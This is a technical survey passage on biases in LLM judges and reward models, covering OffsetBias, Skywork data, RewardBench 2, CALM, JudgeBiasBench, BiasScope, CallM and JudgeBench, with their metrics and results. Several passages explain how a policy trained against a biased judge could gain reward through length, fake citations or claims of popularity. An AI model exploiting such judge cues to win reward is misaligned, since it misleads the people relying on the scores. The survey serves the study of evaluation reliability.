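Park and colleagues ran six judges, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on existing test sets, one of which was LLMBar. They looked for patterns in the errors, guessed at a bias that would explain each pattern, and tested the guess on further examples. They accepted a bias if most of the judges did worse on examples with the pattern. They accepted six biases and wrote or adapted 80 test items for them, which make up EvalBiasBench.

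The last two columns give the number of items that FsfairX got right before and after the OffsetBias data.

| Bias | What attracts the judge | Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer response | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Concreteness | Citations, figures and technical terms | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Empty reference | An invented answer when the user forgot to attach the text | 13 | 7 | 6 |
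| Content continuation | A continuation of the user's text in place of the task | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Nested instruction | An answer to a question inside the user's text | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Familiar knowledge | A well-known fact or idiom close to the one in the prompt | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Length would confound the results in the other five categories if the bad response were also the longer one. Park and colleagues found that accuracy started to fall once the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one, so they edited the items to stay under that ratio.

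The total number of correct answers rose from 57 to 62. The length category gained seven, more than the net increase, and familiar knowledge lost four. Most categories have a dozen items, so a change of one or two means little. Park and colleagues take the loss on familiar knowledge as a sign that their data may not cover every bias. They also added the data to the training of a judge built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes its verdict as text. That judge's accuracy on empty references rose from 35% to 92%, while FsfairX got one fewer item right in that category.

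### How the training pairs resemble LLMBar's

The OffsetBias training set contains 8,504 pairs. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but it could not produce them at the right level of difficulty. They then asked for particular kinds of error without requesting polish, which worked because GPT-4 writes polished text anyway.

For 3,062 of the pairs they used what they call the off-topic response method:

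1. GPT-4 reads an instruction and writes a similar one. The correct answer to the new instruction should look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original, without being one.
2. GPT-4 checks that the two instructions really ask for different things.
3. A weaker source answers the original instruction. This is GPT-3.5 or the reference answer in the source dataset.
4. GPT-4 answers the new instruction, and its answer becomes the rejected response.

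Park and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted this from LLMBar's GPTInst subset, where GPT-4 also wrote the altered instructions. Alpaca, one of their four sources of instructions, also supplied some of LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. Like Zeng and colleagues, they dropped the easy pairs, which were those that both GPT-3.5 and a judge of their own got right.

The other 5,442 pairs come from the erroneous response method. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original instruction but includes a fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The example in the prompt is a pleasant paragraph about the kookaburra that says the bird originated in Korea. The method resembles the one behind LLMBar's GPTOut subset, in which GPT-4 tried to write plausible but unhelpful answers, though Park and colleagues don't say they took it from there.

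An ablation in the paper shows what each group of pairs contributed to the judge built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose basic training data is 268,000 ordinary preference pairs. HHH is a set of 221 comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column gives agreement with the verdicts of people and GPT-4. The first row is calculated from the paper's subset scores, weighted in the same way as the other rows.

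| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| With erroneous pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| With both | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |

The off-topic pairs raised the LLMBar score by more than 8 points and left the other two scores almost unchanged. Park and colleagues attribute the LLMBar gain to the similar construction of these pairs and the benchmark. The erroneous pairs alone did not raise the LLMBar score, but they raised both of the other scores by about 4 points. The HHH set is small enough that a 4-point difference could be partly luck, but MT-Bench has over 2,000 comparisons, so the gain there is clearly real.

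The gains within LLMBar fit the same account. Training with both kinds of pair raised accuracy from 73% to 92% on GPTInst and from 64% to 81% on Neighbor, the two subsets in which the rejected answer responds to a different question. Accuracy on GPTOut rose by only one point, from 59.6% to 60.6%, even though the erroneous pairs resemble that subset.

### Where the pairs went next

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) included all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs in the training set they released in October 2024. The set has about 82,000 pairs, roughly a tenth of them from OffsetBias. Reward models trained on it ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard that month, and the paper lists four other research groups that had already adopted the data. A later version of the set was the starting point for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million pairs.

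In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard in 2025 were built directly or indirectly on the same base model, or used highly similar training data. The OffsetBias pairs may be only a small part of what those models share, but most developers near the top used closely related data, and part of the most popular dataset followed the method used for a fifth of Chat Hard.

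Training on the OffsetBias pairs is legitimate, because they are new text and training a model on the kind of example it gets wrong is an ordinary way to improve it. But it makes a high score harder to interpret. The reward model might have learned to disregard polish and check whether the response does what the user asked, or it might have learned to recognize LLMBar's wrong answers, which tend to be fluent, a bit long, similar in style to GPT-4's, and slightly off topic.

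The second possibility is plausible because GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote every rejected response in the training pairs, while the preferred ones came from GPT-3.5 or existing datasets. A reward model could therefore reduce its training loss by marking down prose that sounds like GPT-4. Park and colleagues consider both this explanation and the more favorable one, and do not choose between them. They also warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using it only alongside other preference data. GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in the usual training sets, so adding those pairs helps offset the bias.

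### What happened on a new benchmark

A test with new prompts should help distinguish between the two explanations. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 and compared its scores with those on the first version, both for existing reward models and for models they had trained themselves in a controlled set-up. Across 17 of their own models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.97. It was weaker for the existing models, and they suggest this may be a sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark.

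The comparison is suggestive, but the correlation could be weaker among outside models for other reasons. They differ in size, base model and training method, while the controlled models share a code base and vary in a few chosen respects. Many of the outside models also have similar scores near the top of RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Some of the controlled models had trained on the Skywork set, including its OffsetBias pairs, and the correlation among them stayed very high. So if capture did occur, the data alone may not explain it. Repeatedly choosing data, settings and checkpoints by their RewardBench score could have the same effect, and the controlled models were not chosen that way.

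Figures in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu and colleagues support the suspicion that some reward models have been fitted to RewardBench. GPT-4o, which nobody trained specifically for RewardBench, scored 86.7 on it, well below the 93.1 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. On six newer benchmarks, GPT-4o averaged 67.7 and the Skywork model 65.1. Liu and colleagues also found that, across 31 open reward models, going from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring higher scores on newer tests. They cite other studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between RewardBench scores and the results of using a reward model to select responses or train a model.

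The most direct evidence on Chat Hard comes from two parts of RewardBench 2, Focus and Factuality. For Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, Malik and colleagues took new prompts from real users, had a language model alter them slightly as in LLMBar, and grouped one answer to the original prompt with three answers to altered versions. Guessing therefore scores 25%. Factuality uses the same format, but its wrong answers contain subtle factual errors. A reward model that has learned not to be swayed by polish should do well on both.

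Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on different data. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

| Starting model | Training data | Focus | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 93.7 | 62.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 88.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork | 92.3 | 62.5 |
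| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 90.7 | 74.3 |

Reward models trained on the Skywork data became very good at rejecting answers to the wrong question, but they were more than 10 points worse than the Tulu-trained ones at rejecting answers with false statements. This suggests that they learned to check whether an answer is on topic, rather than to ignore polish in general. Results for outside models show the same pattern. The first Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.2% on Focus, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86.2% for Claude Opus 4, but it trailed both on Factuality, with 69.9% compared with 75.5% and 82.7%.

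These results can't all be attributed to the OffsetBias pairs, because the pairs make up only a tenth of the Skywork set and Malik and colleagues did not test the set without them. The Skywork set is also a third the size of the Tulu set, which could account for some of the difference on Factuality.

### The case for targeted data

Checking whether an answer addresses the question is still a real and useful skill when a reward model has been deliberately trained to do it. The high Focus scores support this view. The prompts there were new and the answers came from a wide range of models, so a reward model could not do well by remembering particular texts or recognising GPT-4's style. Although the wrong answers were produced by the same method as before, the skill carried over to new material.

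The ablation also shows that targeted pairs can help a judge with comparisons very different from those pairs. The erroneous pairs improved agreement with the MT-Bench verdicts, although they have little to do with how MT-Bench was made. Several of the answers in MT-Bench come from GPT-4, and people usually prefer them to answers from weaker models such as Alpaca, so a judge that had only learned to dislike GPT-4's style would have lost accuracy there. The full OffsetBias data also raised FsfairX's score on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, from 86.4% to 90.6%, but lowered its Chat score from 99.4% to 97.2%, a difference of about eight pairs.

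The loss on Factuality is avoidable too. Trained on both datasets together, the reward model built from Tulu 8B SFT kept most of the gain on Focus and nearly all of its accuracy on Factuality. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the series trained on 26 million pairs, scored well on both, with 98.4% on Focus and 84.6% on Factuality.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that reward models trained on such pairs learn a real but narrow skill. They get better at detecting off-topic answers, even on prompts they have never seen, but not at detecting that a fluent, relevant answer is false. Missing false answers is probably the more important failure in training, because the policy usually stays on topic. A Chat Hard score of 90% from a reward model trained on the Skywork data is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't swayed by polish than the same score from a judge that has never trained on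 pairs of this kind.

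## CALM, which alters an answer and checks whether the verdict changes

Adversarial pairs rarely show which cue misled a judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). Most of its tests change one thing at a time, either in an answer or in the prompt around it, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Twelve biases and what CALM changes

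| Bias | What changes | Items | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | GPT-4-Turbo lengthens the worse answer with redundant sentences | 500 | Surface |
| Authority | An answer gains an invented book citation, web address or quotation | 150 | Surface |
| Sentiment | GPT-4-Turbo rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | 500 | Surface |
| Position | The answers appear in a different order | 439 | Context |
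| Compassion fade | The prompt names the models that wrote the answers | 439 | Context |
| Bandwagon | The prompt claims that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer | 150 | Context |
| Distraction | The prompt adds an irrelevant fact, such as that Assistant A loves pasta | 439 | Context |
| Diversity | The prompt gives one assistant an identity, such as refugee or Muslim | 150 | Context |
| Self-enhancement | Nothing; the judge and other models score the judge's own answers | 150 | Context |
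| Refinement awareness | The judge also sees the draft behind an improved answer | 500 | Context |
| Fallacy oversight | GPT-4-Turbo scrambles the better answer's reasoning but keeps its conclusion | 500 | Not a superficial cue |
| Chain of thought | The prompt tells the judge to solve the question before comparing | 439 | Not a superficial cue |

The surface changes matter most when a judge supplies rewards, because a policy controls only the text of its own answers. It can't reorder the answers or edit the judge's prompt, although its answer could include a claim that most people agree with it.

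Fallacy oversight is a different kind of failure, because a judge that accepts nonsensical reasoning has misjudged the quality of the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, criticise CALM for calling this a bias. Ye and colleagues also reverse the scoring for this test, counting a changed verdict as correct because the scrambled answer should lose. The chain-of-thought test measures whether a chain-of-thought instruction makes the judge more accurate. It did for most judges, with gains of 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 7% for GLM-4.

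The verbosity, sentiment and fallacy tests use 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question. It was told to make both correct and about equally long, but one less clear and coherent. Most of the other tests use 439 answer pairs from public DPO training sets, which cover areas including code, truthfulness and role-play.

### From the original pair to the second verdict

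In one item, the judge compares two answers for the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Answer A names the method, multiplies the matching elements and gets 11. Answer B also gets 11 but explains the steps more clumsily, in terms of "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". For the verbosity test, an LLM expands B into a chatty monologue that reaches the same result. For the authority test, B instead gains a reference to an invented 2020 book on basic arithmetic. Ye and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to choose A every time, because B is the worse answer both before and after either change.

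GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict did change on another authority item. The user asks whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades, and both answers correctly say it has fallen. Answer A explains why many people believe otherwise. Answer B cites World Bank figures showing that extreme poverty fell from 36.2% of the world's population in 1990 to 9.2% in 2017. GPT-3.5-Turbo first chose A for its extra context. After Ye and colleagues added an invented web address to B, it chose B, praising the answer's use of World Bank statistics.

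Ye and colleagues attribute the changed verdict to the fake reference, but it might have changed without one. The World Bank figures were in B from the start, and the judge's explanation never mentions the web address. Ye and colleagues also ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, where a model can give different verdicts on identical prompts.

CALM's example of bandwagon bias is weaker still. GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of freshly baked bread, and its verdict changed from A to B when the prompt included a claim that 70% of people preferred B. But its first explanation listed butter and the smell that fills the kitchen as strengths of A, and only B mentions those. It seems to have favored the same description both times and mixed up the labels at first.

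### Robustness has to be compared with consistency

To allow for chance, Ye and colleagues collect three verdicts on each item: a first verdict $y$, a verdict $\hat{y}$ after the alteration, and a repeat $y_{\text{rand}}$ with nothing changed. Over a dataset $D$, the robustness rate (RR) and consistency rate (CR) are

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{I}(y^i = \hat{y}^i), \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{I}(y^i = y^i_{\text{rand}})$$

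where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The table gives both rates for six judges from 2024.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GLM-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics and science pairs** | | | | | | |
| Verbosity | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.884 |
| Sentiment | 0.804 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.651 |
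| Nothing changed (CR) | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| **Preference pairs** | | | | | | |
| Position | 0.566 | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.760 |
| Compassion fade | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Bandwagon | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.791 | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Authority | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.865 | 0.779 |
| Distraction | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
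| Diversity | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.914 | 0.826 |
| Nothing changed (CR) | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.904 |

The ranking of the judges depends on the bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust to position, authority, distraction and diversity, but the least robust to bandwagon claims. ChatGPT did worst on position and best on sentiment.

GPT-4-Turbo's robustness score for authority was 0.846, close to the 0.856 rate at which it repeated its own verdict when nothing had changed, so the citation accounts for very little of the instability. GPT-4o scored 0.791 on the bandwagon test against a consistency rate of 0.925. That 13-point difference is about twice the margin of error for 150 items, so the claim about public opinion did have an effect. The size of the claimed majority hardly mattered, since GPT-4o's robustness stayed between 0.773 and 0.805 as the majority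 went from 60% to 90%. Being able to spot bandwagon claims didn't protect GPT-4-Turbo. It found every one when Ye and colleagues asked it to look for bias in judging prompts, but its robustness to them was only 0.638.

Even the comparison with consistency can miss a bias. Suppose that a judge chooses the first answer in a pair with probability $p$, and that an alteration changes this to $q$. The first verdict then matches an unaltered repeat with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and the altered one with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. That pair's contribution to the difference between the two rates is

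$$\mathrm{RR} - \mathrm{CR} = (q - p)(2p - 1)$$

If the judge is undecided, with $p = 0.5$, this is zero whatever the alteration does. A fake citation could make the judge choose the second answer every time, and robustness would still equal consistency. A judge that was certain on 71% of pairs and chose at random on the rest would have about the same consistency rate as GPT-4-Turbo, 0.856. On the pairs where it chose at random, a citation could decide the verdict without lowering the robustness rate. Counting how often the judge picks the answer with the citation, before and after the citation is inserted, would reveal the effect.

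### A robust judge can still be inaccurate

A judge that always picks the first answer would have perfect robustness and consistency on the verbosity test, but it would be right only half the time if the answers were in random order. Of the tests in the table, only the position test would expose it. A judge that prefers the worse answer from the start also passes the verbosity test, because CALM lengthens that answer and the verdict stays the same.

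*BabelJudge* (2026) includes changes that should affect the verdict, such as deleting an answer's final sentences, shuffling its sentences and changing its numbers. A judge should prefer the original each time, so one that ignores the text can't score well by giving the same verdict every time.

The self-enhancement score has a different problem, because it treats a judge that underrates its own answers the same as one that overrates them. Ye and colleagues divide the score a judge gives its own answers by the score other models give those answers, and report how far the ratio is from 1. Qwen2's error was 16.1%, because it gave its own answers 7.64 and the other models gave them 6.58. ChatGPT's error was 8.9%, but it scored its own answers lower than the other models did, at 5.21 against 5.72. A judge that scores all answers generously would also appear to favour its own.

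### Whether an altered answer keeps its quality

CALM's results depend on the alterations preserving an answer's correctness and meaning. In the verbosity test, CALM instructs GPT-4-Turbo to add redundant sentences but no new information. The longer dot-product answer departs slightly from these instructions by adding the rule that a negative times a negative is positive, which could help a student, and a "ya know?"

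Padding might lower an answer's quality. *BabelJudge* assumes it does, and treats an answer with repeated sentences as strictly worse than the original. This matters little for CALM's verbosity test, which lengthens the answer that was already worse, so that answer should still lose. The test would be unfair only where the extra text made the worse answer the better one.

The sentiment test is much more exposed to this problem because half of its conditions alter the better answer. The table shows robustness rates by tone and by which answer was altered.

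| Tone | Better answer altered, ChatGPT | Better answer altered, other five judges | Worse answer altered, all six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.80 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Sad | 0.66 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Angry | 0.64 | 0.24–0.38 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Fearful | 0.64 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.92–0.99 |

Five of the six judges changed their verdict on most pairs when the better answer was made to sound sad, angry or fearful, but rarely when the worse answer was. The overall sentiment scores of 0.65 to 0.80 average these very different results. The judges evidently penalize emotional answers, but it isn't clear that doing so is a mistake.

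In one item, the user asks whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly say no, one formally and one in slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, first preferred the formal answer. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in an angry tone, with remarks such as "Get it right!", Claude chose the slang answer. Its stated reason was that a confrontational tone might put users off. The judging prompt asks for the more helpful answer, and a rude answer is arguably less helpful than an equally correct friendly one.

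Both answers in the same item also make an alphabetizing mistake unrelated to tone, putting "laughter" after "litter" when it comes before "lever". Claude still called the formal explanation accurate, an error that the robustness rate can't measure.

Zhou and colleagues added a quality check to their own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. For each bias, they altered 500 response pairs that had human preference labels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the responses again. They dropped any altered pair if Gemini disagreed with the original human label. For the surface biases, this removed between 21% of the pairs (sentiment) and 42% (length).

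The check also removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. Bad rewriting can't explain these losses, because the only alteration was a short statement of identity before the preferred response. Probably Gemini's verdicts already differed from many of the human labels before the alteration, or the cue changed them. If the cue changed them, the check removed some of the pairs that show bias most clearly, and the benchmark may underestimate bias in judges that resemble Gemini.

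### Why bias matters more between similar answers

Ye and colleagues found larger effects on the preference pairs than on the mathematics and science pairs. They suggest that the answers in the preference pairs were closer in quality, so a small bias could reverse the verdict. But the two sets mostly had different alterations, which might also explain the difference. For example, a claim that 90% of people prefer an answer may be more persuasive than padding. Sentiment alterations to the mathematics and science pairs also produced some of the largest effects in either set.

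The consistency rates are better evidence. When nothing was changed, judges repeated their verdicts on 97% to nearly 100% of the mathematics and science pairs but on only 86% to 93% of the preference pairs, so they were less certain about the preference pairs even before any answer was altered. Zheng and colleagues' position swaps also support this, since GPT-4 became more consistent as the gap between the two models widened.

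The Bradley-Terry formula shows why a bias is more likely to change the verdict when two answers have close scores. Suppose adding a fake citation to an answer raises its score by half a point. If the other answer was two points ahead, its chance of winning falls from 88% to 82%. If it was only 0.2 points ahead, its chance falls from 55% to 43%, and the answer with the citation becomes more likely to win.

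This second case is common when a judge compares a policy's own samples. Responses from one model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, but some are longer or contain more citations. The cue may then determine which response training rewards. CALM's rates give such cases little weight. By the formula for RR minus CR, the close pair lowers robustness by 0.012, compared with 0.048 for the pair two points apart, even though the citation moved the close pair's probability about twice as far. Position bias is also a greater problem when a judge chooses among several samples at once. With three or four answers, most of CALM's judges had a robustness rate below 0.5, though a verdict can also change in more ways when there are more answers.

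### Newer judges

JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases and tests 11 LLM judges and seven reward models. For surface biases, a Gemini model adds the cue to the worse response and weakens or removes it in the better one. Zhou and colleagues score only the pairs that the judge got right before the alteration. With $c$ for the gold label, their bias sensitivity rate is

$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y = c \text{ and } \hat{y} \neq c}{\text{number of pairs with } y = c}$$

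A lower rate is better. Unlike CALM, this measure gives a judge no credit for keeping a wrong verdict. The table gives the rate in per cent for some of the judges, next to their accuracy on the unaltered pairs. The last two rows are reward models, to which the position and bandwagon tests don't apply.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Length | Formatting | Bandwagon | Position | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
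| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – | – | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – | – | 23.3 |

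The newer judges are much less biased than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but their weaknesses differ. Length misled o4-mini almost three times as often as it did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while bandwagon claims misled o4-mini less than half as often. The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy before the alterations, but the cues reversed twice as many of the Llama model's correct verdicts as the other model's.

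CALM has a repeat run, but the bias sensitivity rate has no equivalent, so it includes verdicts that would have changed anyway. Zhou and colleagues' counts allow a rough correction. If chance alone changed the verdicts, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be about equally common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 changes from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, an excess of 93, or 2% of the 4,504 pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, an excess of 22%. After the correction, the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo looks even larger, and most of Claude's 10.2% may be noise.

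Judges seem to do better when they reason before giving a verdict. On a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports scores of 83% to 91% across several biases without a thinking mode and 91% to 94% with one. Those ranges exclude verbosity, which remained difficult. Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning for the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, without a separate reasoning phase, did about as well as o4-mini.

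*Judging the Judges* also found style bias, measuring it between 0.10 and 0.76 before any mitigation, and warns that this could penalize models that use little markdown. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests seven biases, including formatting and a confident tone, with 500 items each. For its authority test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to incorrect answers and leaves the correct ones plain. The test combines CALM's controlled changes with the gold labels of an adversarial pair, so a judge that accepts the embellished answer is clearly wrong.

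### Biases that no list names

All these tests look for biases that someone has already thought of. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A teacher model starts with seven known biases and adds them at random to the worse responses in RewardBench pairs. The judge under study compares each pair and explains its verdict. When the judge is wrong, it has to defend its reasoning at greater length, and the teacher looks for new biases in what it writes. The teacher then adds each candidate bias to the worse responses in a separate test set, JudgeBench, and *BiasScope* keeps the bias if the judge's error rate goes up.

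The biases Lai and colleagues found include preferences for unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The number of biases found ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Across seven judges, the biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 points. Some may be spurious, because a candidate bias was accepted if it increased errors at all, and with many candidates a few will pass by luck. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder set on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

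*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to correct biases without naming them. CallM, which has no connection with CALM, works on the judge's stated confidence $f(X)$ that people will prefer the first of two answers. It defines bias as a systematic gap between that confidence and actual human choices, $Y$, within some group $g$ of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer:

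$$\mathrm{bias}_g(f) = \max_I \left| \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I \,\right] \right|$$

Here $I$ is a band of confidence, such as 60% to 80%. Ordinary calibration can miss this kind of bias. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in a set of answers, half of them longer than their rivals and half shorter. If people choose the longer ones 60% of the time and the shorter ones 80% of the time, the judge's confidence is correct on average but off by 10 percentage points in each group. Multicalibration requires this error to be small for every group in every confidence band.

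CallM corrects a judge's confidence after the judge has given its verdicts, without changing the judge's weights. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' embeddings, together with the judge's confidence. An algorithm called MCGrad uses labelled comparisons to search these features for regions where the judge's confidence diverges from human choices, and corrects the confidence there. This doesn't require specifying which property of the answers, such as verbosity, a region corresponds to.

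The method's mathematical guarantee depends on what the embeddings capture. An unnamed bias can survive perfect calibration only if the embeddings miss both part of the judge's error and part of what defines the group. The remaining bias can then be as large as $\lambda\varphi/p_g$, where $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ measure the missing parts and $p_g$ is the group's share of all comparisons. With $\lambda\varphi = 0.01$, this is 2 points for a group that makes up half the data but 50 points for one that makes up 2%, so rare biases are the hardest to rule out. If a developer names the bias and supplies the group labels, this remaining bias is zero.

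The tests of CallM used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge and covered five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. Without group labels, CallM cut the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for verbosity and 46% for a judge's preference for its own model family. Adding group labels reduced the verbosity error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 points. Part of the accuracy gain may come from using thousands of labels to learn what people prefer, since the largest improvements tended to be on the largest datasets.

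CallM uses human choices as the standard, so it removes a judge's preference for length only where it differs from people's own. In AlpacaFarm, raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time. A judge perfectly calibrated to those raters would predict the same rate, and a policy trained on its verdicts would still learn to write longer answers.

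## JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers from the same model

CALM's tests mostly keep an answer's content and change how it looks or what surrounds it. JudgeBench, the test set into which Lai and colleagues inserted their newly found biases, instead pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The two look much alike because the same model wrote both.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the criteria a judge should apply. The judge should check first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and should consider style only if both responses pass the first two checks. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain. "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts an answer. By the same ranking, a correct answer should beat a wrong one however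 well the wrong one is written.

LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, but Tan and colleagues wanted to test whether they can tell which answer is correct, on questions too hard for crowd workers to judge reliably. They argue that people may favour the longer or more plausible-sounding answer to such questions.

### Building pairs from one model's mixed results

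The method assumes a model that gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others will also have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. It has four steps.

1. Take hard questions that come with a known answer or an automatic check.
2. Sample several answers to each question from GPT-4o. The knowledge questions got five each.
3. Check every answer, and keep only the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.
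4. Pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, logic puzzles and similar problems | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench, competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming-contest problems | 42 |

An automatic check can reject a correct answer because of its format. When told to write the letter of its chosen option five times, GPT-4o picked the right option but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the check marked it wrong. A pair that included this response would have had two correct answers, and a judge could have earned the point by spotting the typo. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini also check the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics answers, and dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed.

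Taking both answers from GPT-4o keeps style roughly constant. If the answers came from two models, the weaker model's errors might be obvious, and a judge could rely on differences in writing habits or favour writing like its own. JudgeBench's correct answers average 562 tokens and its incorrect ones 561. Individual pairs can still differ in length, but a judge that always chose the longer answer should be right only about half the time.

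This makes a low score hard to interpret. A judge drawn to polish does worse than chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but on JudgeBench it would be right about half the time, as would a judge that ignores polish but can't find the error. JudgeBench therefore tests whether a judge can find an error when surface cues give little help, and doesn't directly measure how strongly those cues sway the judge.

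The gold label depends only on the final answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a response with a correct final answer may still be harder to read or have less complete reasoning than the incorrect one. Some correct answers may also be lucky, since the prompt for knowledge questions told GPT-4o to take its best guess when unsure.

### What a guessing judge would score

A judge sees each JudgeBench pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Two ties or contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Under this rule, judges that can't spot errors can get very different scores.

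| Judge | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0% |
| Always declares a tie | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each verdict | 25% |
| Chooses at random between the first answer, the second and a tie | 33% |
| Always picks the longer answer | about 50% |
| Reward model that gives random scores | 50% |

A reward model scores each response separately, so reversing the order can't change its verdict. For a judge that never declares a tie, the score depends on its accuracy $a$, averaged over the two orders, and on the share of pairs $i$ where its verdict changes with the order:

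$$\text{score} = a - \frac{i}{2}$$

A judge that can't spot errors picks the correct answer half the time. It scores 50% if its verdicts are always consistent, and its score falls toward 0% as they become less consistent.

This affects several of the paper's claims. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would score 25%, so their description is right only if GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the order changed. They also place most fine-tuned judges well below the random baseline. One of these, JudgeLM-7B, scored 25.1% and was inconsistent on 59.7% of the pairs. A guessing judge that was equally inconsistent would score about 20%, so JudgeLM-7B was probably slightly better than chance.

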